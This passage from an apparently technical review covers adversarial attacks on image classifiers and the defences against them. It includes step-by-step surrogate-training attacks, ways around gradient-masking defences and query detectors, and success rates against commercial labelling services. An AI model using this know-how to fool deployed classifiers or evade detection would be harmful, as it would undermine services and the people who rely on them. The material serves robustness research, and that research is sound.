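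This method finds a nearly optimal evasion without mapping the boundary, which for a general convex region can take exponentially many queries. But the guarantee depends on the norm. For L2 perturbations, Nelson and colleagues proved that any method needs at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((d − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case to come within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum (here ε is the allowed error, not the attack budget). With 3,072 dimensions and a factor of 2, that is more than 10¹⁹¹.

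The bound offers less protection than it seems to, because it applies to an attacker who must be sure that no much shorter perturbation exists. In practice, an attacker can use any perturbation within the budget. The bound also describes the worst convex region, but Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary around a typical photograph is close in many directions.

### Blind search and guided search

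Guessing directions at random is hopeless even when a roughly correct one would do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, calculated how many guesses are enough. They considered directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. To find one whose cosine similarity with the gradient is at least ζ, with a failure probability of at most δ, it is enough to draw

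m = −(ln δ) e^(Cdζ²)

directions at random, where C is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, a similarity of 0.1, a 50% chance of success and C = 1, this gives 0.693 × e^30.72, or about 1.5 × 10¹³. If the boundary is flat, even that direction needs a perturbation ten times as long as the shortest one.

Fewer guesses may also be enough. The similarity of a random direction is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, so a similarity of 0.1 is 5.5 standard deviations above average. About 47 million guesses would then give an even chance of finding a direction at least that similar. That is still far too many, and for an ImageNet image the same estimate exceeds 10³⁰⁰.

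With the one-query turns, 48 comparisons typically produce a turn with a similarity of 0.1 to the best one, by Xu and colleagues' formula. Each comparison gives the attacker the sign of the slope along one turn, and the attacker can add up many such signs, whereas a failed random guess tests a whole direction at once and reveals almost nothing about what to try next.

Attackers can use even fewer queries on images because neighbouring pixels tend to affect the score in the same direction. RayS, a 2020 attack for L∞ budgets, starts by moving every pixel value up. It splits the image into two blocks and tests whether reversing either one brings the boundary closer, then does the same with four blocks, then eight, and so on. The first eight rounds involve 510 reversals, although an ImageNet image has 150,528 separate signs. RayS measures distances by binary search, which takes many queries.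 *ADBA* (2024) avoids many of them by testing two reversals at the same distance. If only one changes the model's answer, that one is better, and the attacker doesn't have to measure either distance to the boundary exactly.

The attacker also doesn't need every sign. Liu and colleagues cite results from SignHunter, an earlier score-based attack, in which the correct signs for the largest 20% to 30% of gradient components were enough to fool a network on more than 70% of images. A linear model shows why. If its weights are normally distributed, the largest quarter of them account for about 52% of ‖w‖₁. An attacker who gets those signs right and guesses the rest at random still produces about half the maximum change in score.

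Liu and colleagues' own attack, DPAttack, starts from a random pattern with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the picture under attack, because they found that networks tend to be most sensitive to the kinds of detail that vary most within ordinary images. Generating the pattern takes no queries. On a standard ImageNet network, the boundary was on average 0.078 away in the L∞ norm along these patterns, compared with 0.363 for normally distributed noise. DPAttack then reverses patches of the pattern whose values share a sign, so it has between 6,000 and 20,000 units to search instead of 150,528 values.

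The regularity is limited, so large blocks can capture the gradient only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that, among the largest 2% of gradient components, the sign changed about every pixel in convolutional networks and every two pixels in a vision transformer.

### Success at equal query budgets

Liu and colleagues compared several attacks on ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs and an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 of 255 levels. The table shows the share of images on which each untargeted attack succeeded.

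| Query limit | HopSkipJump (2019) | RayS (2020) | ADBA (2024) | DPAttack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A simpler version of DPAttack, with a fixed patch size, succeeded on 37% of images within ten queries. Ten queries allow little searching, so most of those successes must have come from the starting pattern.

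The comparison puts HopSkipJump at a disadvantage because it estimates continuous directions, while the other three attacks use the up-or-down patterns that suit an L∞ budget. Some of its results also fell slightly as the query limit rose, which suggests that separate runs differ by a few percentage points.

Xu and colleagues used L2 perturbations instead, and measured the average length each attack reached on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v4, an older convolutional network. They didn't run the original Boundary Attack, but they included the Biased Boundary Attack, a 2019 variant that is also guided by a surrogate model. Their own 2025 attack, ARS-OPT-S, adds momentum to Sign-OPT and tries only coarse patterns.

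| Method | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 28.4 | 14.2 | 56.3 | 30.9 | 22.6 |
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 15.4 | 7.4 |

The images contain 268,203 values, so a change of length 3.9 typically alters each value by about two levels, and one of length 11.7 by about six. The coarse patterns account for most of the improvement on this network. Without them, the new method reached a length of 9.3 after 10,000 queries in the untargeted attack, slightly worse than Sign-OPT's 8.8.

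Targeted attacks remain much harder. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that the attacker must first find a direction that leads to the chosen class. Directions based on randomly chosen photographs of other classes reached the target class at some distance in 21% of CIFAR-10 trials, but in only 0.5% of ImageNet trials. Using a photograph of the target class raised the ImageNet figure to 10%.

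GuidedRay tries many altered versions of a photograph of the target class, using one query for each, before it refines a direction. With an L∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 14.4% of images within 500 queries and on 81.0% within 5,000. HopSkipJump succeeded on 3.5% and 51.8%. On ImageNet, GuidedRay reached only 40.2% within 5,000 queries, even with a budget of 0.2, a very visible change of 51 levels. Using thirty photographs of the target class instead of one raised this success rate to 77.4%.

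Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that, with full access to the model, targeted perturbations needed to be only slightly larger than untargeted ones. The boundary of a particular class can therefore be close to an image and still be hard to find from the model's labels.

Adversarially trained models withstood these attacks much better. On one such CIFAR-10 network, GuidedRay's success rate after 5,000 queries was 5.7%, and HopSkipJump's was 1.2%. These models gave the attacker the same kind of answers as the undefended ones, so the difference came from their training.

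Label-only attacks also work on commercial services. Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack on image-labelling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. With a budget of 0.05, it changed the top label on 75% to 100% of photographs, using a median of 21 to 23 queries. But a changed label isn't always a serious error, because a service with many overlapping labels might switch from one reasonable description to another.

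### Hidden scores, query limits and detection

Developers can make scores less informative without hiding them completely. If the model in the worked example rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the three queries would give weight estimates of 0.59 and 0 instead of 0.5 and 0.25. An attacker could improve the estimates to 0.47 and 0.23 by using steps of 2 instead of 0.1. Larger steps work here because the model is linear. In a network, the slope may be quite different that far away, so rounding makes the weights harder to recover. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, consider truncated or noisy scores an easy defence against score-based attacks.

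Such measures do little against an attacker who uses only labels. Rounding the scores usually doesn't change the winning class, and the attacker can still make the comparisons described above if the scores are withheld entirely. Brendel and colleagues showed that the Boundary Attack also defeats defensive distillation, a training method that makes gradients hard to use, because the attack doesn't use gradients. Hiding scores also hurts honest users, who can no longer tell a confident answer from a guess.

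How much a query limit helps depends on the attacker's goal. A limit of 500 queries would have cut GuidedRay's success rate from 81.0% to 14.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 30.4% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. An untargeted attack still succeeds on 92% of images within the same limit. To stop most untargeted attacks, a service would have to allow fewer than 50 queries, and many ordinary customers send more than that. The limit also has to apply to each person or company, so its effect depends on how reliably the service can tell its customers apart.

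Stateful detection looks for the pattern of an attack instead of counting queries. The service keeps a record of past inputs and raises an alarm when it receives many near-duplicates, which label-only attacks usually have to send. Blacklight, a well-known example, stores short fingerprints of each input and compares them with those of new inputs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it caught nearly every run of the older attacks, typically within about a dozen queries, which is too few for most of those attacks to succeed.

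But honest customers also send similar images. A system that checks only for similarity may flag successive frames from a security camera as an attack. Lee and colleagues therefore also examine how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores that ordinary video should lack. The researchers report detecting nearly all of the attacks they tested, with far fewer false alarms than systems that rely on similarity alone.

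Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one customer in a thousand is an attacker and the system wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag about fifty honest customers for every attacker it catches. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that existing detectors miss, as do Lee and colleagues, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nobody is probing the model.

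All of these measures require the developer to see the queries. They offer no protection for a model that runs on the attacker's own device, where nobody else can count or compare the inputs. The developer also has little to examine if the attacker builds an adversarial example on a surrogate model and sends the target only the finished image.

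## Why an input made for one model fools another

An attacker who builds an adversarial example on a surrogate model needs it to transfer, that is, to fool a target model it was not made for. Szegedy and colleagues' first examples often transferred, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives success rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

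A linear approximation shows what transfer depends on. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss. If the attacker moves the input a distance ε along g_s, the target's loss rises by about

ε ‖g_t‖ cos(g_s, g_t)

An attack made for one model does the most damage to another when the target's loss is steep and the two models' gradients point in similar directions. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, credit both factors to earlier work by Demontis and colleagues, along with a third, the variability of the loss the attacker optimises. For larger changes to the input, transfer depends on where the two models' boundaries lie. Explanations of adversarial vulnerability differ on why separately trained models should have similar gradients or boundaries.

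### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

When Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors through a surrogate, the attacker knew what kind of classifier the target was. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker without this knowledge can succeed using only a few realistic inputs and the target's labels.

1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
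2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
4. For each image, compute the surrogate's gradient for the class that the target chose. Make a new image by moving every pixel by 0.1 according to the gradient's sign.
5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.
6. Attack the surrogate with the fast gradient sign method and send the results to the target.

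Step 4 places new queries where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the labels they receive help locate the target's boundary. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

The researchers tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on MNIST digits they had uploaded but did not reveal its design. A surrogate that started from 150 test digits reached only 81.20% accuracy, but its adversarial examples fooled the MetaMind network 84.24% of the time at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Another surrogate started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It reached 67.00% accuracy and its examples succeeded 78.72% of the time, so a surrogate evidently doesn't have to be a good classifier to be useful to an attacker.

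The researchers then used either a neural network or logistic regression as the surrogate to attack models trained by Amazon's and Google's services. The table shows how often the adversarial digits fooled each service's model.

| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
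| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

For the 2,000-query runs, the researchers periodically reversed the direction of the pixel changes and, after the first few rounds, expanded only a random sample of the images. An attacker who queries the target directly needs new queries for every image, whereas one with a finished surrogate can produce any number of adversarial examples without another query.

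The targets were easy, however. The budget was large for MNIST, both services' models got about 8% of clean digits wrong, and Amazon's was itself a logistic regression. On colour images of traffic signs, the success rate at the same budget was 64% to 69%.

Attacks built on a surrogate can work better than attacks built on the target. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network with perturbations of 0.15 and attacked it with perturbations of 0.3. Examples computed from the network's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples from a surrogate fooled it 38.54%. The training had made the network's gradients a poor guide to its boundary without moving the boundary far enough from the inputs. When they trained with perturbations of 0.3, both success rates fell below 1.4%.

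### Causing any error or a chosen one

A targeted attack transfers only if the second model gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how much harder this is than causing any error. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks (VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet). Untargeted examples made for one network fooled the others on 61% to 95% of the photographs. Targeted examples nearly always worked on the network they were made for, but produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time.

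These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 out of 255 levels. Changes of less than 2 levels also fooled the surrogate but didn't transfer well. This fits Crawford and colleagues' later finding that the smallest successful perturbations mostly exploit quirks of a single network.

The researchers mapped the labels each network assigned across a flat slice through image space to see why the chosen label rarely transfers. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient, and the other was a random direction. Around the original photograph, all five networks had a region of correct labels with similar borders. Farther out, their labels differed, even among the three ResNets. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels on the slice, so moving within it could not produce most target classes. The map covers a single photograph, but it illustrates how two models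 can have similar borders around the correct class and still assign different labels outside them.

Attacking several surrogates at once improves both untargeted and targeted attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues optimised each perturbation against four networks and tested it on the fifth. Untargeted attacks then succeeded at least 94% of the time, with a smaller change of about 17 levels. Targeted attacks succeeded on 11% to 46% of photographs, depending on which network was left out, with a change of about 30 levels. The researchers also tested the targeted examples on Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and label set they did not know. There, 18% produced a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. The researchers judged closeness by eye because Clarifai used different labels.

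Targeted transfer from a single ordinary surrogate was still difficult in 2026. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks, six of them designed to transfer, from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three ordinary networks of other designs. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, the best targeted attack succeeded 11.7% of the time on average, and the other six stayed below 2%. Untargeted success ranged from 6.2% to 71.9% at that budget but only from 2.8% to 14.3% at 4/255. High transfer rates in the literature therefore depend partly on large budgets, at which a perturbation may damage the image enough to confuse any model.

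### Shared features and aligned boundaries

Ilyas and colleagues argue that an input made for one model can fool another because separately trained models learn many of the same fragile patterns from shared data. Their relabelling experiment supports this explanation, as do Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which did not rely on shared patterns and almost never transferred between models.

Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found many independent directions in which changing an image of a digit causes an error. For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the adversarial examples that transferred spanned a space of about 25 dimensions. Two models' regions of errors are more likely to overlap when each region has more dimensions. The boundaries of paired models also lay at similar distances from ordinary images, even when the models were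 of different types. The distances were similar both along adversarial directions and along the line between two ordinary images from different classes. A perturbation that goes well past one model's boundary will therefore usually cross the other's.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular, yet a single step of about 23 levels along one network's gradient fooled the others on 75% to 93% of the photographs. Random noise fooled them much less often. The images' high dimensionality may explain part of this. In an image of 150,528 values, changing each value by 23 levels gives a step with an L2 length of about 35 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gradients had a cosine similarity of only 0.02, this step would still move the image 0.7 along the target's gradient, compared with 0.09 for a typical random direction. A large perturbation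 may therefore transfer between models whose gradients are only slightly aligned.

If two models have aligned decision boundaries, an input that fools one will fool the other almost by definition. This does not explain why separate training runs produce aligned boundaries. Shared features and shared internal geometry are both possible reasons.

Some weaknesses that models share appear to be very simple. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) trained filters that add to each pixel a weighted sum of itself and its eight neighbours, so each filter has only nine weights. The filters fooled several ImageNet networks on 30% to 80% of images, and those trained on one network also worked well on others. Nine weights can hold little information about any one network, so the filters must exploit a sensitivity that the networks have in common, probably to edges. But the filters could change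 images by a root-mean-square amount of up to about a tenth of the pixel range, so ordinary image damage may account for some of the errors.

### Rotated copies and rearranged ones

If attacks exploit interference between features, they should transfer to networks whose features overlap in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues proved a simple version of this for their linear networks, in which a matrix W_e compresses the input and the vectors w_j and w_k read out the scores of classes j and k. Suppose that a second network is a rotated copy of the first. Its matrix is QW_e and its vectors are Qw_j and Qw_k, where Q is a rotation, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The best perturbation for turning class j into class k is then proportional to

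(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The rotation cancels, leaving exactly the formula for the first network. Because a rotation preserves the angles between features, the two networks can have entirely different weights and still be most vulnerable to the same attacks.

Changing the angles can make the same attack useless. In the earlier example, four classes share two dimensions, with A opposite C and B opposite D. The attack subtracts 0.08 from the evidence for A and D and adds 0.08 to the evidence for B and C. The table shows its effect on three networks that all correctly answer A before the attack.

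| Network | Logits of A and B before | Logits of A and B after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: A opposite C, B opposite D | 1.00 and 0.70 | 0.84 and 0.86 | B |
| The same network after a quarter turn | 1.00 and 0.70 | 0.84 and 0.86 | B |
| Rearranged: A opposite D, B opposite C | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.90 and 0.80 | A |

In the rearranged network, A and D cancel each other. The attack lowers both by the same amount, so the logit of A doesn't change. The same happens with B and C.

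Stevinson and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on geometry in trained networks by varying which classes tended to have evidence at the same time. Training tends to keep features that often occur together from interfering with each other, so correlations in the data limit how the network can arrange them. The researchers trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data and, for each kind, tested attacks on 45 pairs of networks.

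| Correlations in the data | Resulting arrangement | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Differs from run to run | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | Paired classes perpendicular, the rest free | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring active together | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

The networks behind the 5% figure had the same design and learned from the same kind of data, but their weaknesses were mostly different. In this task, shared data was enough for transfer only where it forced the networks into the same arrangement.

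The experiment favours shared geometry over shared features as an explanation for transfer, but only in a setting with no fragile patterns to share, since every input number is real evidence for its class. The correlations also changed the inputs under attack, so the three conditions differed in more than their arrangement. The evidence for image classifiers is less direct. Across vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, the pattern of overlaps between classes had a correlation of 0.99 when the last layer was squeezed to two dimensions, and 0.80 with ten. This makes shared geometry plausible in real networks but does not show how much of their transfer it causes.

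### Robust models as surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that hard-to-fool models are good sources of attacks on other models. From 36 image classifiers, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, they chose four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, using both versions of each. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a method that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

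| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained surrogate models produced stronger attacks on targets both with and without adversarial training, especially on those with it. The same pattern held for attacks between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

However, the attack allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, while the robust models had trained with perturbations of only 2/255. They also misclassified roughly a third of clean photographs. The low accuracy of 13.16% therefore reflects existing errors and general image damage as well as shared weaknesses.

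Wang and colleagues reduced these problems by using a budget of 4/255 and only photographs that every model classified correctly. They compared four ordinary classifiers with four adversarially trained (robust) ones. For each model and photograph, they marked each pixel value with the sign of its loss gradient, +1 or −1, if the gradient's magnitude exceeded a small threshold, and with 0 otherwise. They then computed the cosine similarity between models' maps. It was close to zero for pairs that included an ordinary model, but consistently positive between robust models, whose sensitive pixels were concentrated on the visible object.

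Robust classifiers have fewer weaknesses than ordinary ones, but they have a larger share of those weaknesses in common. PGD examples made on one robust classifier fooled another on 1.4% to 13.6% of photographs, with an average of 5.8%. Direct attacks on these models succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time, so the transferred attacks were between a tenth and a third as successful. Examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks on an average of 2.8% of photographs, even though the same attack succeeded on every photograph against the ResNet-50 itself.

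Sharing a design did not make examples transfer well between models that were trained differently. Examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of photographs, and examples made on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

The researchers warn that one successful attack can expose a whole family of defences. The 5.8% average for robust classifiers only weakly supports this. The evidence is stronger for purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Examples optimised through one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight others and the undefended classifier. But every system in that test used the same classifier, and the attacker had full access to it, so the figure doesn't apply to a target whose classifier is also hidden.

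These results favour the explanation that networks share features, though not the fragile ones that Ilyas and colleagues emphasised. The patterns that survive adversarial training are more closely tied to what is visible in the picture, and there are fewer of them for different networks to learn. In an example from Awad and colleagues, a robust network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and background.

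Interference is a less natural explanation, because Gorton and Lewis found signs that adversarial training makes a network's features less crowded. Networks with less crowded features could still arrange them more similarly to one another, but neither study of robust surrogates measured this.

### Which similarities matter most

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated several possible causes of transfer by training 60 detectors of manipulated or generated faces. They combined six network designs with two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as swapped faces, and the fifth contained all four. They perturbed 2,000 fake images against each detector, with a budget of 8/255, and tested them on the other 59.

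The experiments used AutoAttack and a second attack that looks for a perturbation that still works after small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. The second attack also pushes the image some way past the boundary. The table shows how many percentage points each similarity added to the success rate when the other measured properties were held fixed.

| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | Transformation-resistant attack |
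|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type of network (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The large effects of pretraining and training data under the transformation-resistant attack support the idea that attacks transfer through features the models share. An attack that has to survive small changes to the image can make little use of one network's quirks, so it relies on patterns that other networks also detect. The backbone's large effect under AutoAttack suggests that a network's design also shapes the boundary close to an image, in ways that shared data can't explain. Mamede and colleagues offer a similar interpretation but did not measure gradients or internal representations. They trained each combination only once, and detectors with the same backbone and pretraining may have started from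 identical weights, which would exaggerate the backbone's effect.

Attacks using a single surrogate chosen without knowledge of the target had average success rates of only 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the other attack. But different surrogates fooled the target on different images. The researchers therefore also counted an image as vulnerable if either attack worked using any surrogate that had a different backbone from the target and was trained without the target's full set of fake images. On average, 64.48% of images were vulnerable. That figure assumes the attacker can try 60 to 80 versions of each image and notice when one works, so it measures how exposed the target is rather than how often one attempt would succeed.

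None of these studies varied features and geometry independently. Researchers could do so in an image classifier by fixing the vectors that compute the class scores before training begins. They would train pairs of networks on the same photographs. In some pairs, both networks would have the same overlaps between classes, and in others the overlaps would differ. If attacks transferred better within the matching pairs, that would suggest geometry has an effect of its own.

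A second set of networks would all have the same overlaps, but each would learn from photographs with different fragile patterns added. A drop in transfer between these networks would suggest that transfer depends on shared features. Fixing the last layer doesn't fix how earlier layers arrange features, so a negative result for geometry would be evidence only against interference between the classes themselves.

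## Whether training can move the boundary out of reach

Adversarial training tries to move the decision boundary away from the data, whereas keeping a model secret or monitoring its queries for attacks leaves the boundary where it is. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of zero, meaning that a strong attack fools it on every test image while staying within the usual limit on how much an image may be changed. Adversarial training has raised that figure to about 75%, but progress has been slow and resource-intensive, and researchers disagree about why.

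### A search inside a search

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem in 2017:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack that PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting inputs. In practice, the two steps alternate.

1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on each against the current weights.
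2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images and their correct labels, and take one training step.
3. Discard the perturbations, because they suited the old weights, and start again with the next batch.

Step 2 can treat the perturbation as fixed if the perturbation maximises the loss, because the gradient at that point is then also the gradient of the maximum. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so a weak inner attack can give the outer loop misleading gradients.

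In the worked example, the input is (2, 1), the weights are (0.5, 0.25), and the boundary is 1.67 away in the L∞ norm. With a budget of 0.5, the worst perturbation moves the input to (1.5, 0.5). One training step of size 0.5 on that point changes the weights to about (0.72, 0.32) and the distance to 1.69. An ordinary step on the original input would have left the distance at 1.67. If adversarial training continues, the distance approaches 1.75.

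Each step of the inner attack needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

A single-step attack takes much less compute but is less reliable. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet networks adversarially and found that this made them robust to single-step attacks. But some of the networks did better on perturbed images than on clean ones, because the attack had used the correct label to build each perturbation and the networks had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. Another failure, catastrophic overfitting, occurs when a network trained with a fast attack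 suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a fast training method failed this way in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it stayed robust in all four runs and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. The only method in the comparison that did better uses several attack steps and takes several times as much compute.

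### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences seemed to work at first because they disabled the attack used to test them. Multiplying both weights in the worked example by 100, for instance, raises the score to 125, and 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the probability of "positive" to exactly 1. This makes the input gradient, (p − y)w, zero, so PGD never moves the input. A careless tester would report perfect robustness, although the boundary hasn't moved. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this failure in networks trained on voting data and traces it to rounding.

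Researchers call this gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as occurring when a defence's local gradient doesn't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues had already seen a symptom when adversarial examples made on a surrogate model fooled an adversarially trained network nearly four times as often as examples made from the network's own gradients.

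In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference that year, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven depended on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it was one of the two that held up.

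Fairly simple methods can get around defences that obscure the gradient. If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values, the attacker runs that step normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence makes random changes to each input, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Label-only attacks avoid the problem because they don't use the model's gradients.

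Gradient masking still misleads researchers. The 2024 evaluation of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence found a loss surface full of spikes, which became much smoother once the evaluators switched off the defence's randomness. Two existing tests would have shown that the original results were untrustworthy. But a defence that alters its inputs can provide real robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One failed under attacks designed for it, while another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy.

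### What a robustness score measures

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, made careless testing less common. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and a varied set of attacks. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD, one of which replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick above wouldn't stop this attack. A third attack looks for the nearest boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores.

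The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020, it listed the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%, slightly below the roughly 46% they had measured. Four other published defences, with clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, scored less than 1.4%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, notes that in almost every case AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original publication reported.

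A measured score is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Testers can't check every perturbation. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out, they count an image as safe when their attacks fail, and a better attack may succeed later. Different strong attacks now tend to give similar scores for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a difference of about one percentage point between a 40-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. Scores for unusual defences are more likely to be too high, because a standard attack may not suit them.

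### The records in late 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset. The newest leaderboard entries date from 2024.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
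| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet figure is the highest on the leaderboard, but Zeyu Wang and colleagues reported a higher one in 2024. Their model, AdvXL, reached about 71%. It is much larger and was trained on a dataset of more than a billion images.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set all three records in the table by modifying networks that others had already trained adversarially. The method measures the average output of each channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image, and replaces any output close to that average with the average itself. Small deviations from the average matter little for clean images, but an attacker can combine many of them. The change raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%, with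 almost no loss of clean accuracy.

The replacement also sets the gradient to zero wherever it applies. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks the gradient, but they give two reasons to think the improvement is real. On a small network, accuracy under Square Attack, which needs no gradient, rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an attack that avoids changing the outputs the method would erase. It lowered the small network's robust accuracy from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the unmodified network's 51.56%. However, this attack does not replace the zero gradient with a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues would have done, and Amini and colleagues didn't run it on the record-holding models. The scores before the modification are therefore the safer estimates.

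Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how well people would do on the same CIFAR-10 test. Three members of their team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right, which put average human accuracy at 90.46%, compared with 73.71% for the network. The human figure is rough because it depends on that assumption and a sample of three people. The attacks also targeted the network rather than people.

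### Proving a safe radius

Some methods provide a guarantee instead of an upper bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

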